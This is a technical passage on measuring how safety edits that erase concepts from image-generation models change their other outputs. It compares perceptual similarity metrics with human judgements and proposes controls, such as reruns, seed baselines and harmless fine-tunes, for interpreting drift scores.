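In tests by Ding and colleagues, SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.948 with the LIVE ratings. On TID2013, which has 24 types of distortion to LIVE's five, the correlation fell to 0.727. LPIPS fell further, from 0.932 to 0.670. Good agreement with human ratings on a few familiar distortions is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on unfamiliar ones. Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026), in *A new Image Similarity Metric*, note that SSIM is still a de facto standard, and show a BAPPS example in which all five judges chose the patch that SSIM ranked lower.

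Ding and colleagues fitted DISTS to KADID-10k, a database of 81 photographs, each distorted in 25 ways at five strengths. Observers compared a photograph with one distorted version at a time and rated how perceptible the distortion was (Hepburn, Santos-Rodgriguez and Portilla, 2024, *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*). The texture part of DISTS's training used no human ratings.

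In 2026, Saini and colleagues used 65 of the KADID-10k photographs to compare several measures. They paired distorted versions of the same photograph and kept the 387,603 pairs whose average ratings differed significantly. DISTS put the better-rated version closer to the original in 93.0% of these pairs, LPIPS with VGG in 82.9% and SSIM in 78.4%.

The DISTS figure is not a fair test, because Ding and colleagues trained DISTS on all of KADID-10k, including these photographs. LPIPS was trained on BAPPS, and SSIM was trained on neither dataset. Still, DISTS also leads on TID2013, which it was not trained on. Saini and colleagues report rank correlations there of 0.818 for DISTS, 0.670 for LPIPS with VGG and 0.627 for SSIM. The backbone also matters a good deal for LPIPS, which reached 0.824 on KADID-10k with AlexNet but only 0.724 with VGG.

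All three percentages also look high because the task was easy. Many pairs set a faint distortion against a severe one, and the significance filter removed the closest 23%. Even plain pixel error matched the ratings on 81.2% of pairs, more than SSIM did. When Saini and colleagues tested only pairs with nearly equal pixel error, across four databases, DISTS matched the ratings on 74.4% and LPIPS with VGG on 65.3%.

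People rated each distorted version in KADID-10k separately, and Saini and colleagues inferred from those ratings which of two versions people would choose, which seems reasonable. They also ran a small study in which ten people chose directly between two versions. On all 16 trials built from rated pictures, the majority picked the version with the better rating. DISTS matched the majority on only 4 of those 16 trials, but Saini and colleagues had deliberately selected trials on which the measures disagreed.

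A more serious problem for drift studies is that equal LPIPS distances don't always mean equal damage. Saini and colleagues fitted a straight line between LPIPS distance and average rating, and for three types of colour distortion the line was off by more than one point on the five-point scale. These ratings suggest that the same distance, such as 0.2, can reflect different amounts of change, which an average LPIPS score doesn't account for.

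### DreamSim and changes in content

The judgements so far concern damage to a fixed picture. DreamSim's developers wanted a measure that also responds to differences in pose, layout and content, so they collected a dataset, NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarities). They used text-to-image models to create pictures that resemble each other but differ in these ways, and asked people which of two variations was closer to a reference. *DiffSim* (2024) reports that NIGHTS contains 20,019 sets of three images, 2,120 of them reserved for testing. After training on these choices, DreamSim responds mostly to foreground objects and to what a picture shows, though colour and layout also affect it.

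The changes judged in NIGHTS are much closer to what a safety edit does than those in BAPPS. For example, NIGHTS contains human judgements about the sort of change an edit makes when it alters a frog's pose, and BAPPS does not. DreamSim also did best of the four measures on PIPAL, a database that includes pictures from restoration programs and generative networks. Saini and colleagues report rank correlations with human ratings of 0.759 for DreamSim, 0.704 for DISTS, 0.612 for LPIPS with VGG and 0.363 for SSIM.

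DreamSim may handle resampled texture better than DISTS. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compares 10,000 pairs of crops from real textures with pairs of one real and one generated crop. DreamSim gave the smallest distance to the pairs of real crops more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS. This is indirect evidence about human judgement, because it relies on the assumption that people would see the real crops as more alike.

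NIGHTS was designed to collect judgements that are nearly automatic and shared by all observers. This makes the answers reliable, but it presumably leaves out cases in which people would disagree about whether a picture has changed much. Its developers also ran a same/different test, but Ghazanfari and colleagues noted in 2023 that the results were not yet public. The 2AFC choices alone can't show how large a DreamSim distance must be before people notice a difference.

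A single similarity score may also be too coarse. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* asks people to compare images in a particular respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Someone checking an edit that erased a celebrity would probably care most about whether other people still look like themselves, and could ask raters about that directly.

### From damaged photographs to edited models

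Schioppa and colleagues found an average LPIPS distance of 0.08 after one edit and 0.21 after another. To conclude that people would see less change after the first edit, one has to assume that judgements of small patches apply to whole pictures, that judgements of damage apply to changes in content, and that equal distances represent equal visible change for different prompts.

These assumptions are fairly safe for mild edits. If the edited model draws the same scene with softer detail or a slightly different colour, the change resembles the distortions that people judged in BAPPS and KADID-10k. A gap as wide as that between 0.08 and 0.21 would then probably match what viewers see, even if the exact ratio means little.

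LPIPS scores are much less reliable when an edit changes who or what is in the picture. Zhang and colleagues collected judgements on patches 64 pixels square, each of which would cover one sixty-fourth of a picture 512 pixels square. They chose such small patches partly to keep the meaning of a picture from influencing the judgements. Their observers judged texture, sharpness and colour, and could not report that a patch belonged to a different person. If an edit replaces an actor with a similar-looking stranger, the LPIPS data don't show how large people would find the change.

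The opinion scores in LIVE and KADID-10k don't separate difference from loss of quality, because the reference is a good photograph and every other version is a damaged copy of it. An edited model can produce a picture that is very different from the original model's and just as good. Neither database contains such a case, so a measure fitted to those ratings is not based on any human judgements of such pictures.

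Some direct evidence suggests that human judgements transfer poorly to new kinds of change. When Zhang and colleagues trained a whole network on the human judgements they had collected, instead of only the LPIPS weights, it got better at predicting choices about artificial distortions but worse at predicting choices about the output of real programs. Both sets consisted of small patches of photographs, so going from one to the other was a much smaller step than going to the output of an edited generator.

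*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) tested LPIPS on images made by adjusting noise until a network's internal features matched those of a photograph. People then judged whether each result looked closer to the photograph or to the starting noise. For one network trained against adversarial changes, people chose the photograph 99.5% of the time. By LPIPS distance, the result was closer to the photograph only 53.6% of the time, averaged over several backbones. For the ordinary version of the same network, the figures were 5.3% for people and 0.4% for LPIPS.

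Nanda and colleagues conclude that LPIPS is a reliable stand-in for people because it ranked the networks in much the same way. That is enough for finding out which network is better, but an estimate of how often people would recognise the photograph based on LPIPS would have been off by 46 points. LPIPS might likewise put two safety edits in the right order and still give a poor idea of how much of the change people can see.

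### A test of visible drift

A study with people could settle this for a particular edit, and some existing studies come close. The viewers Gandikota and colleagues recruited judged only artistic style. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) had people compare generated pictures of objects such as sofas and observatories, three at a time, to build a scale of perceived similarity. A same/different test on matched pairs of images, one from the original model and one from the edited model, would measure visible drift more directly.

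The design could follow that of Zhang and colleagues, but with whole pictures and many more observers per pair. For each retain prompt, both models generate a picture from the same seed. Observers see one picture for a second, then a short blank, then the other picture, and answer "same" or "different". The order of the two pictures is random. Half of the prompts should be close to the erased concept and half unrelated to it.

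A large share of the trials should be catch pairs, in which the same picture appears twice. Without them, an observer who always answers "different" would appear to detect every change. Half of the catch pairs should repeat a picture from the original model and half a picture from the edited one, so that observers can't learn to associate one model's style with the answer "different". Including a few pairs with an obvious change makes it possible to identify observers who are not paying attention.

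Let h be the share of changed pairs that observers call different, and f the share of identical pairs that they call different. If people either see a change or guess, and guess "different" at the same rate f in both cases, then the share d who really see it satisfies h = d + (1 − d)f. This gives

d = (h − f) / (1 − f)

In an example with invented numbers, thirty observers each judge 40 identical pairs, 30 pairs from prompts related to the erased concept, and 30 pairs from unrelated prompts.

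| Pairs (invented data) | Trials | "Different" answers | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1,200 | 180 | 15.0% | – |
| Related prompts | 900 | 600 | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Unrelated prompts | 900 | 282 | 31.3% | 19.2% |

The corrected rate for the related prompts is (0.667 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 0.608. The correction removes more than a third of the apparent drift for the unrelated prompts. The corrected rate over all changed pairs is 40%, but the drift is much more visible near the erased concept than elsewhere.

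The same data show which pairs are at least one JND apart. A corrected rate of 75% requires a raw rate of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79, so at least 24 of the 30 observers must call the pair different. This classification is rough, because with 24 votes out of 30 the true raw rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%. The group averages are more precise, but the 900 answers behind each are not independent, because each observer and each pair contributes 30 of them. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observers at random and rerunning the analysis. Here it would make sense to resample the prompts as well.

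The correction doesn't suit observers who have only a vague feeling that something has changed, because they are neither seeing the change nor simply guessing. The study should therefore report the raw rates too. False-alarm rates also differ between people, so it is safer to check that the result holds using each observer's own rate. Identical pairs account only for observers' mistakes, not for how much an unedited model's pictures vary between runs.

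After collecting the votes, researchers could plot them against LPIPS, DISTS or DreamSim distances and find the distance at which 75% of people see a change. That threshold would hold only for similar edits, picture sizes and backbones, but it would give the scores a meaning they now lack. Hepburn and colleagues suggest finding the best-fitting measure by treating the votes as draws from a binomial distribution whose probability depends on the distances. They developed this method for 2AFC choices, but it also applies here. Unlike a simple count of correct predictions, the method gives a vote of 30 to 0 more weight than one of 16 to 14.

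Finding out how large people think the changes are requires a second task. Observers could see the original model's picture beside pictures from two edited models and choose which of the two is closer to the original. Comparing many edits this way need not take long. By the rule of thumb in *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling*, about 46 of the 120 possible three-picture comparisons are enough to place ten pictures on a single scale.

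A third task tests whether people mind the changes. Observers read the prompt, see both models' pictures without labels and say which they prefer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they prefer the original model's picture 52% of the time for the related prompts. On average, then, observers easily see the drift but hardly object to it. But the same 52% would result if 90% of observers preferred the original for half of the prompts and only 14% did for the other half, so preferences need to be reported for each prompt.

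## How much of a paired difference comes from the edit

Viewers can judge how visible a change is, but not what caused it. Suppose the original and edited models draw a frog from the same seed, and the LPIPS distance between the two pictures is 0.3. Lowering the model's numerical precision or changing the number of sampling steps can produce a distance that large without the safety edit. To interpret the score, a researcher needs to know how large a distance such changes produce, and the distance between two pictures that share only the prompt.

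### Why small deviations can change the whole picture

The layout of a picture depends on the first, noisiest steps of sampling. Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, measured this on FLUX.1-dev and other large flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. In a flow model, the half-finished picture at noise level σ is a mixture,

x_σ = (1 − σ) x₀ + σ ε

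where x₀ is a finished picture and ε is the starting noise. Sampling runs from σ = 1, which is pure noise, to σ = 0. At every step, the network's output implies a guess at the finished picture.

Duan and colleagues compared these guesses with the final picture in five bands, from broad shapes to fine detail. They first subtracted the average over several seeds, which leaves only what the seed determines. Their score is a cosine, with 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for no relation. In the three models they tested this way, the four coarser bands all reached 0.5 while σ was still above 0.9, and the finest band reached it only below 0.87. In one example, a woman already had her final pose and hat at σ ≈ 0.97. Broad shapes appear first because they vary far more between seeds than details do, so they are visible through noise that still hides the details.

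Duan and colleagues split the noise into two parts to find out which one matters. On most of the models, the coarse part was the averages over 2-by-2 blocks of values, and the fine part was the remainder. They replaced one part with new random values, kept the other part and the prompt, and sampled again. When they replaced the fine part, the early guesses had a cosine of 0.86 to 0.98 with those of the original run on all four models, so the composition stayed largely the same. When they replaced the coarse part, the cosine was within 0.04 of zero. The block averages make up only a quarter of the noise's values, but they account for nearly all of the seed's effect on the layout.

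A safety edit can change how the network responds to the starting noise, even though the noise itself stays the same. If the response differs slightly in the first steps, the two models may produce different layouts, which later steps don't correct. Duan and colleagues took pictures from a three-step sampler, mixed the original noise back in and continued with many small steps. The pictures returned to those of the full 50-step sampler only when the noise level went back above 0.99, almost to the start of sampling.

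They also measured how much of the damage happens early. When samplers with two to four steps took over from the 50-step sampler near σ = 0.9, the distance between the final pictures fell by 25% to 52%. The rest came from the later steps. The same test would suit a safety edit. If the original model runs to σ = 0.9 and the edited model finishes the picture, any remaining distance comes from how the edited model fills in the original model's layout.

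Guidance can make early deviations larger, because it exaggerates the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt by a factor α. If an edit adds an error e₁ to the estimate with the prompt and e₀ to the one without, the combined error is

α e₁ − (α − 1) e₀

Bich, Boretti and colleagues (2026), in *Diff4Diff*, analyse this effect for quantization. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and equally large, guidance multiplies their variance by α² + (α − 1)². For α = 4 that is 25, so the typical error becomes five times as large. But if the two errors are the same, the combined error equals that shared error. An edit that shifts both estimates alike therefore does less damage than one that shifts them differently.

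Bich and colleagues also measured how much a model's images can change when no change in behaviour is intended. They ran two image models with 4-bit arithmetic and compared the pictures with those from the ordinary 16-bit versions, using the same 1,000 prompts and the same seeds. With one quantization method, the average LPIPS distance was 0.50 for Z-Image and 0.26 for Chroma1-HD, but image quality, measured by Image Reward, fell by almost the same amount in both (0.051 and 0.048). Rounding alone can therefore produce an LPIPS distance of 0.26 or even 0.50, and a larger distance does not necessarily mean a greater loss of quality.

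### A floor and a ceiling for LPIPS

Duan and colleagues provide reference values that help interpret a raw LPIPS score. They compared pictures that FLUX.1-dev made in 50 steps against other pictures for the same prompts. They used the AlexNet version of LPIPS, first with the pictures shrunk from 1,024 to 512 pixels on a side and then at 128 pixels.

| Compared with the 50-step picture | LPIPS at 512 pixels | LPIPS at 128 pixels |
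|---|---|---|
| Same noise, 100 steps | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Another seed, 50 steps | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Same noise, 4 steps with the default sampler | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| The same picture, heavily blurred | not given | 0.43 |

The 100-step value can serve as a floor. Doubling the number of steps makes the sampler follow the same path more accurately, and hardly anyone would call that a change in the model's behaviour. Another seed gives a ceiling, the distance between pictures that share only the prompt. A score d then has a position between the two:

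position = (d − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For FLUX.1-dev at 512 pixels, a score of 0.30 gives (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.58 − 0.20) ≈ 26%. The edit changed the pictures more than doubling the steps would, but most of the seed's influence remained. This does not mean that 26% of the behaviour changed. Nor is 0.20 of the score measurement error, since an edit that changes nothing still scores zero if the two models run with identical settings on reliable software.

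The ceiling isn't a maximum either. The default four-step pictures score 111% on this scale because they are further from the 50-step pictures than another seed's are. They are blurred as well as different, and LPIPS responds to both. At 128 pixels, heavy blur alone gives a larger distance than another seed does, even though nothing in the picture moves. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to look for damage to quality as well as new compositions.

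Object positions help to separate the two. Duan and colleagues ran an object detector on the pictures and scored the overlap between its boxes, with 1 for identical boxes. Two 50-step pictures from different seeds scored 0.293, since the prompt alone fixes part of the layout. The default four-step pictures scored 0.286 against the 50-step ones, so they kept no more of the layout than another seed would. Even a 28-step picture, the usual number of steps for this model, scored only 0.621. A drift study that used perfect agreement as its baseline would count much ordinary variation as damage.

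These values don't carry over to other settings. With the same model and pictures, a score of 0.20 is exactly at the floor at 512 pixels but about a third of the way to the ceiling at 128 pixels. The average drift scores of 0.08 and 0.21 that Schioppa and colleagues reported come from a different model, which makes 128-by-128-pixel pictures. Without a floor and a ceiling for that model, we can't tell whether 0.21 is a modest change or most of the change that a different seed would produce.

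The distance also depends on the model. Cutting the default sampler from 50 steps to 4 gave an LPIPS distance of 0.63 for FLUX.1-dev, 0.63 for Qwen-Image and 0.60 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but only 0.41 for FLUX.2-dev. Prompts presumably matter as well. Pictures of "a passport photo on a white background" should vary less between seeds than pictures of "a busy market", and so have a lower ceiling. It is therefore safest to measure both reference values on the retain prompts themselves. This doesn't take many pictures. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval for another seed at 128 pixels was only 0.386 to 0.410.

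### What people see when samples diverge

Duan and colleagues also tested whether people's judgements agree with these distances. They had developed a fast sampler that sets the layout in a few low-resolution steps and then fills in the details. Ten participants saw a 50-step picture from FLUX.1-dev between two fast versions made from the same noise, one by this sampler and one by a competing sampler, and chose the version closer to it. They chose the new sampler's picture in 86% of 1,040 trials (95% interval 81% to 91%).

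The 86% is one sampler's success rate, not the rate at which LPIPS agrees with people. The breakdown by distance is more useful for a drift study. Participants chose the new sampler 61% of the time in the fifth of trials where the LPIPS scores were least favourable to it, and 97% of the time in the fifth where they were most favourable. In the 73 trials where the competitor was closer by both LPIPS and DreamSim, participants mostly agreed with the measures, choosing the competitor 77% of the time.

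The data behind LPIPS came from small patches of damaged photographs. This evidence fills part of that gap because people judged whole generated pictures that could differ in layout and content. But the new sampler's pictures also looked better to participants, who preferred them 86% of the time in a separate task without the reference. In the comparison with the reference, participants were told to judge closeness, not quality, but some may have mixed the two.

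In *FoMo*, Lew, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an earlier split looks like a larger change. They took a photograph, added fresh noise up to a chosen level and had FLUX.1-dev turn the result back into a picture. The model only has to restore fine detail when there is little noise, but it has to invent most of the scene when there is a lot. They call the chosen level the forking moment because the new picture diverges from the original from that point on.

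Each of 190 photographs had five versions with different forking moments, and 30 participants ranked the versions by similarity to the photograph. Versions that forked later looked more similar to it. Across 1,982 responses, the rank correlation between the participants' order and the order of the forking moments was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so if 0.970 is an average over responses, most rankings probably matched the forking order exactly.

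A ranking for one photograph doesn't show whether forking at the same moment makes an equally large visible difference for a frog and for a church. Lew and colleagues therefore showed 28 other people two pairs at a time, each built from a different photograph, and asked which pair was more alike. The answers matched the order of the forking moments 90.2% of the time. The match was almost perfect when the moments were more than 40 of the 50 sampling steps apart, but fell to 64.3% when they were 10 steps apart or less. People also disagreed with each other more on these close cases.

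On 20,000 such pairs, the forking moment had a rank correlation of 0.932 with the AlexNet version of LPIPS and 0.904 with DISTS. This supports averaging a distance over many prompts, since it suggests that a large LPIPS score usually means a large visible change whatever the subject. But the pairs ranged from almost identical pictures to almost unrelated ones, and a wide range makes high correlations easier to reach. Two careful safety edits might differ by no more than the close cases that people found hard.

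Lew and colleagues changed the noise but not the weights, so their results apply to safety edits only by analogy. Their method could still give drift scores a more intuitive unit. A researcher could fork the original model's pictures at several steps, measure the LPIPS distance for each, and find the step whose distance matches the edit's. "As different as a picture that forked at step 30 of 50" is easier to imagine than "0.24", and readers can look at examples.

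### When the seeds do not match

A paired score is meaningful only if both pictures in each pair share a seed, and a mismatch is easy to miss. In their study of interference, Benitez Pereira and colleagues applied three erasure methods to three groups of 100 concepts (people, dog breeds and scenes), producing 900 edited models. Each model drew all 100 concepts in its group with four seeds, for 360,000 pictures in all. The team noticed only after generating the scenes and the people that the pictures from before and after each edit had different seeds. They corrected the error for the dog breeds alone, because repeating the rest would have taken too much computing time.

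They disclose the mistake in a separate section and say that it made their measures noisier, especially SSIM and pixel error. It also biased those two measures. When the seeds differ, each comparison includes the difference between two draws for the same prompt, so even an edit that changed nothing would appear to cause large drift. More pictures would not remove this error, because it shifts every score in the same direction. The mismatch makes the average change in CLIP score less precise but does not bias it, because CLIP scores each picture separately.

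The paper nevertheless reports, using SSIM, that interference was greater for more famous people. With unmatched seeds, the original model alone could produce that pattern if the amount its pictures of a person vary between seeds depends on how famous the person is. Comparing pictures from two seeds of the original model for each person would show whether it does.

Such a mistake doesn't show in the output. The program runs without an error, the pictures look normal and match their prompts, and the scores fall in a plausible range. Duan and colleagues saw this when they tested two published fast samplers with the samplers' own noise. The pictures were 0.59 to 0.69 from the reference, about as far as pictures from a different seed. Deriving the noise from the reference's seed reduced the distance by 0.04 to 0.17 but did not change the pictures' quality ratings, so a quality score can't reveal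 whether the seeds match.

### The controls a drift study needs

Four comparisons using the same retain prompts and distance measure would show how much of a paired score comes from the edit.

| Control | What to compare with the original model's pictures | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | The original model again, run through the code for the edited model | Mismatched seeds, software errors and randomness in the hardware |
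| Altered sampler settings | The original model with, say, twice as many steps | Sensitivity to small numerical deviations |
| Another seed | The original model with a new seed | The ordinary variety of pictures for one prompt |
| Harmless fine-tune | The original model after equally long training with no safety aim | Drift that comes with training in general |

An **unchanged rerun** should give a distance of zero or nearly zero. Duan and colleagues used one when they connected two programs that speed up sampling by skipping calculations. With the skipping turned off, both programs reproduced the reference pictures bit for bit, which confirmed that the connection worked. Rerunning a few dozen pictures would have exposed the seed error of Benitez Pereira and colleagues before they generated the other 360,000. If the two models will run on different machines or in batches of different sizes,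 the original run and the rerun should differ in those ways too, because Conde and colleagues found that batch size alone can change a picture.

**Altered sampler settings.** The alteration should leave quality intact, so adding steps is safer than removing them. *TrajCal* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12-step and 16-step pictures from FLUX.1-dev with 50-step ones on 500 COCO captions. The LPIPS distances were 0.47 and 0.42, and the SSIM scores were 0.64 and 0.67. A score that predicts human preference fell from 12.45 at 50 steps to 11.86 at 12 steps and 11.99 at 16, while the match with the prompt hardly changed. Reducing the steps this far lowers quality a little and similarity a great deal, so it would set the floor too high.

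Repeating a comparison under different settings can also test whether a ranking of edits is stable. When Duan and colleagues replaced their 50-step reference pictures with 100-step ones, the gaps between their sampler and the others changed by at most 0.013 in LPIPS, and none changed sign, although the individual pictures had changed by 0.20 on average. A comparison between two edits may therefore be much more reliable than either edit's own score.

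Several new seeds per prompt are better than one, because they show how much the ceiling varies. Prompts whose drift score is at the ceiling need a comparison of many pictures from each model.

Fine-tuning with a harmless aim can still change a model's response to unrelated prompts. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024), Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues taught image models one new subject at a time, such as a particular lamp or cat, from five pictures. They then gave the models 10,000 prompts from real users, few of which related to the new subject, and compared the pictures with the original model's for the same seeds. An unchanged model would have scored exactly 1 on their similarity measure. Almost all prompts showed some drift, and the worst pictures no longer matched their prompts.

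Laria and colleagues also used the models as classifiers, by checking which category name best helped a model remove noise from a photograph. Average accuracy fell by more than 4% on several sets of photographs. For some categories it fell by over 60%, with vacuum cleaners classified as microwaves or laptops. The drift shrank considerably when they trained the model to reproduce the original model's noise estimates, rather than the true noise, on related pictures. Schioppa and colleagues make the same substitution to protect the retain set.

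If five pictures of a lamp can do this, some of the drift after a safety edit probably has nothing to do with safety. A control that retrains the same layers on ordinary captioned pictures, with the same learning rate and number of updates, would show how much. The weights may still move by different amounts, so it helps to report the size of the weight change for both the edit and the control. UCE and similar methods have no training length to match, so a better control for them would be the same kind of edit on a neutral concept.

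Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unchanged rerun scores 0, a 100-step run 0.20, the harmless fine-tune 0.25, the safety edit 0.33 and another seed 0.58. The pairing works, and the edit moved the pictures further than a change of settings would. Training of any kind would have accounted for about 0.25, which leaves roughly 0.08 for the removal of the harmful concept. The subtraction is only approximate. LPIPS adds up squared differences, and

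‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2 a·b

so the two parts add up neatly only if the changes a and b are unrelated and the last term averages out to zero. The subtraction also only divides the drift between causes. Someone who uses the edited model gets the full 0.33.

The controls are more informative prompt by prompt than as averages. For each retain prompt, the researcher can check whether the safety edit changed the image more than the harmless fine-tune did, ideally using several seeds and several fine-tunes. Suppose the edit scores 0.33 on average because a tenth of the prompts are at the ceiling and the rest are close to 0.30. The per-prompt scores would show which subjects the edited model now draws as if from a new seed, whereas the average could be mistaken for mild drift everywhere.

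## What the measures find and miss in image models with erased concepts

Controls can show how much of a drift score comes from the edit, but not whether the score measures the right thing. A valid measure should rise when a model has damage known from another source, and it should roughly agree with other measures of the same damage. It should also not rise after harmless changes, but paired distances do not always meet this requirement. Doubling FLUX.1-dev's sampling steps, with no other change, shifted its pictures by an LPIPS distance of 0.20.

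### Every concept against every other

Benitez Pereira and colleagues measured interference without deciding in advance which concepts an edit would damage. They made 900 edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one person, dog breed or scene erased, and used each version to draw all 100 concepts in the same group. This gives 9,900 pairs of one erased and one retained concept for each group and method. Besides UCE, they used SPARE, which trains the model to draw something else in place of the target (a child for a person, the moon for a scene), and MUNBa, which treats forgetting and retaining as two sides in a bargaining problem.

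They computed five measures for each pair. SSIM and the root mean squared pixel error compare the two models' pictures directly. The change in CLIP score shows whether a picture still matches the concept's name, and the change in BRISQUE, a quality score that needs no reference picture, responds to flaws such as blur and noise. The fifth compares DINOv2 features averaged over four seeds, so it depends less on individual pictures. LPIPS and DISTS are not among the five.

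Benitez Pereira and colleagues found that the similarity between two concepts did not reliably predict how much erasing one would damage the other, so researchers can't safely test only an erased concept's nearest neighbours. They measured similarity in four ways, comparing CLIP's vectors for the names, the DINOv2 features of the original pictures, the activity in the model's cross-attention layers, and lists of annotated attributes. None of these predicted any of the five measures of damage well across all groups and methods, and a regression combining them did no better. One of the clearer relationships, for scenes erased with SPARE, had a correlation of −0.278, so similarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in damage.

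Concepts similar to the erased one are still at higher risk. When SPARE erased a scene, the most similar other scene was among the five worst affected in 56 cases out of 100, compared with about five expected by chance. When UCE erased the giant schnauzer, the four most damaged other breeds were the four most similar to it, and two of them lost more CLIP score than the schnauzer did. But in the other 44 scene erasures, testing only the most similar scene would have missed all five of the worst-affected scenes.

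The football field experiment can test whether the CLIP score detects known damage, because leaving sports scenes out of the retain set should harm them. Across the four sports courts tested, including the indoor basketball court, the score fell by an average of 15.4 points when the retain set contained no sports scenes and by 0.5 when it contained only sports scenes. The pattern was reversed and much smaller for the five scenes unrelated to sport, whose score fell by an average of 0.3 points when the retain set protected them and by 1.1 when it did not. The CLIP score therefore responded as a valid measure should, at least for this one scene and method.

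With the standard retain set, which contained all the other scenes, the indoor basketball court lost 12.4 points, more than the 9.9 lost by the football field itself. Including a concept in the retain set evidently does not guarantee its protection.

The measures agreed less well with each other. Benitez Pereira and colleagues found only a weak relationship between damage measured by CLIP score and damage measured by pixel error. The mismatched seeds for people and scenes may explain part of this, but the two measures also respond to different kinds of damage. After UCE erased the outdoor velodrome, the scenes with the largest pixel errors had become cartoon-like but still showed roughly the right subject. One edit can do several kinds of damage, so a weak correlation does not prove that either measure is faulty.

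### Tests for particular kinds of damage

Other researchers decide what damage to look for and then build a test for it. They usually use a classifier, or a model that answers questions about pictures, to check for that damage.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether erasing one concept damages related ones. Its benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts, including similar-looking animals, artists with similar styles, and things people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. The researchers applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the right concept. For artists similar to the erased one, CLIP recognised the intended style in 69.0% of the original model's pictures and 22.8% of those made after erasure with Receler, which adds small trained modules to the model.

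A paired distance would very likely have risen too, because a change of style affects colours and textures across the whole picture, but it would not have shown whether the new picture still looked like the artist's work. In another example, erasing "cat" removed the tiger from a picture of a tiger on a rocky outcrop. If the landscape stays the same, the LPIPS distance depends largely on how much of the picture the tiger filled, even though the main subject is gone.

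Amara and colleagues also ran one of the few studies in which people compared the two models directly. Eleven participants saw 50 pairs of images of retained concepts, with one image from the original model and one from the edited model. They chose which image had better quality, which had fewer distortions and which matched the text more closely. They preferred the original model on quality and distortions even when the edit used UCE, the method that preserved related concepts best in most of the automatic tests. Their preference was closer to neutral on the match to the text. Participants therefore noticed the damage and disliked it, but nobody asked them how different the two images looked, so their answers can't be used to calibrate LPIPS.

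In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested 33 erased concepts for damage to their neighbours, which they defined for each concept as the 100 words in a dictionary database that CLIP rated closest to it. They generated ten images of each word and measured the share that showed what the word names. MACE erases a concept by redirecting its name to something unrelated. When it erased a celebrity, the share fell from 48.2% to 24.1% on average.

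This way of choosing neighbours can find damage that few people would think to check for. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the models also got worse at drawing bananas. The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight pictures out of ten, while the model edited with Gandikota and colleagues' method did so in two. A paired distance would be large when the banana was missing. The model edited with MACE instead drew a banana in the wrong colour, which SSIM could miss if the grey values stayed similar.

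Saha and colleagues test whether attributes end up on the wrong object. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, and generated four pictures per prompt with the same seeds before and after each of six edits. Other prompts paired the erased object with a retained one. After "bench" was erased, for example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% of the edited models'.

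A paired score on the whole picture could not isolate this damage, because the bench is supposed to disappear. The distance should be large even if the edit works perfectly, and the wooden bird only increases it.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can still compose a scene after a concept is erased. They gave prompts about colours, shapes, textures, numbers and positions to 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with nudity removed by a different method or setting. The average score on one benchmark fell 36.6%, from 0.321 for the original model to 0.203 after ADV, a method that uses adversarial training.

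Paired distances are a poor guide to errors in following the prompt. Moving a dog to the other side of a banana could produce a larger LPIPS distance than removing it, although only the removal contradicts the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog". The original model is also an unreliable reference. On a second benchmark, it drew both requested objects in only 35.1% of cases and put them in the right position in 3.3%. If an edited model corrected one of these mistakes, its paired distance would rise.

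### How FID responds to the same damage

Three of these benchmarks also report FID against photographs, which shows how FID changes when another test finds damage. In the table, ESD is Gandikota and colleagues' method, and the last column gives the other test's score before and after the edit.

| Edit | FID before | FID after | Score on the other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, objects (*EMMA*) | 42.85 | 34.81 | similar objects recognised: 94.5% to 74.6% |
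| MACE, celebrities (Moon and colleagues) | 13.20 | 12.98 | related concepts drawn correctly: 48.2% to 24.1% |
| ADV, nudity (Komaei Koma and colleagues) | 17.87 | 18.48 | composition: 0.321 to 0.203 |
| EraseDiff, nudity (Komaei Koma and colleagues) | 17.87 | 73.11 | composition: 0.321 to 0.052 |

FID rose sharply only when the model had nearly collapsed. In the first two rows, FID improved even though the other test showed substantial damage. *EMMA* includes pictures for the erased objects in its FID, which may explain some of the improvement. The other two benchmarks use ordinary COCO captions, few of which are likely to mention a celebrity or anything similar.

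Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested a gentler method, ResAlign-u. Its FID was 18.49, almost the same as ADV's 18.48, but its composition score fell by only 2.8%, compared with 36.6% for ADV. The CLIP score did distinguish the two methods, falling by 5.1% for ResAlign-u and 23.4% for ADV.

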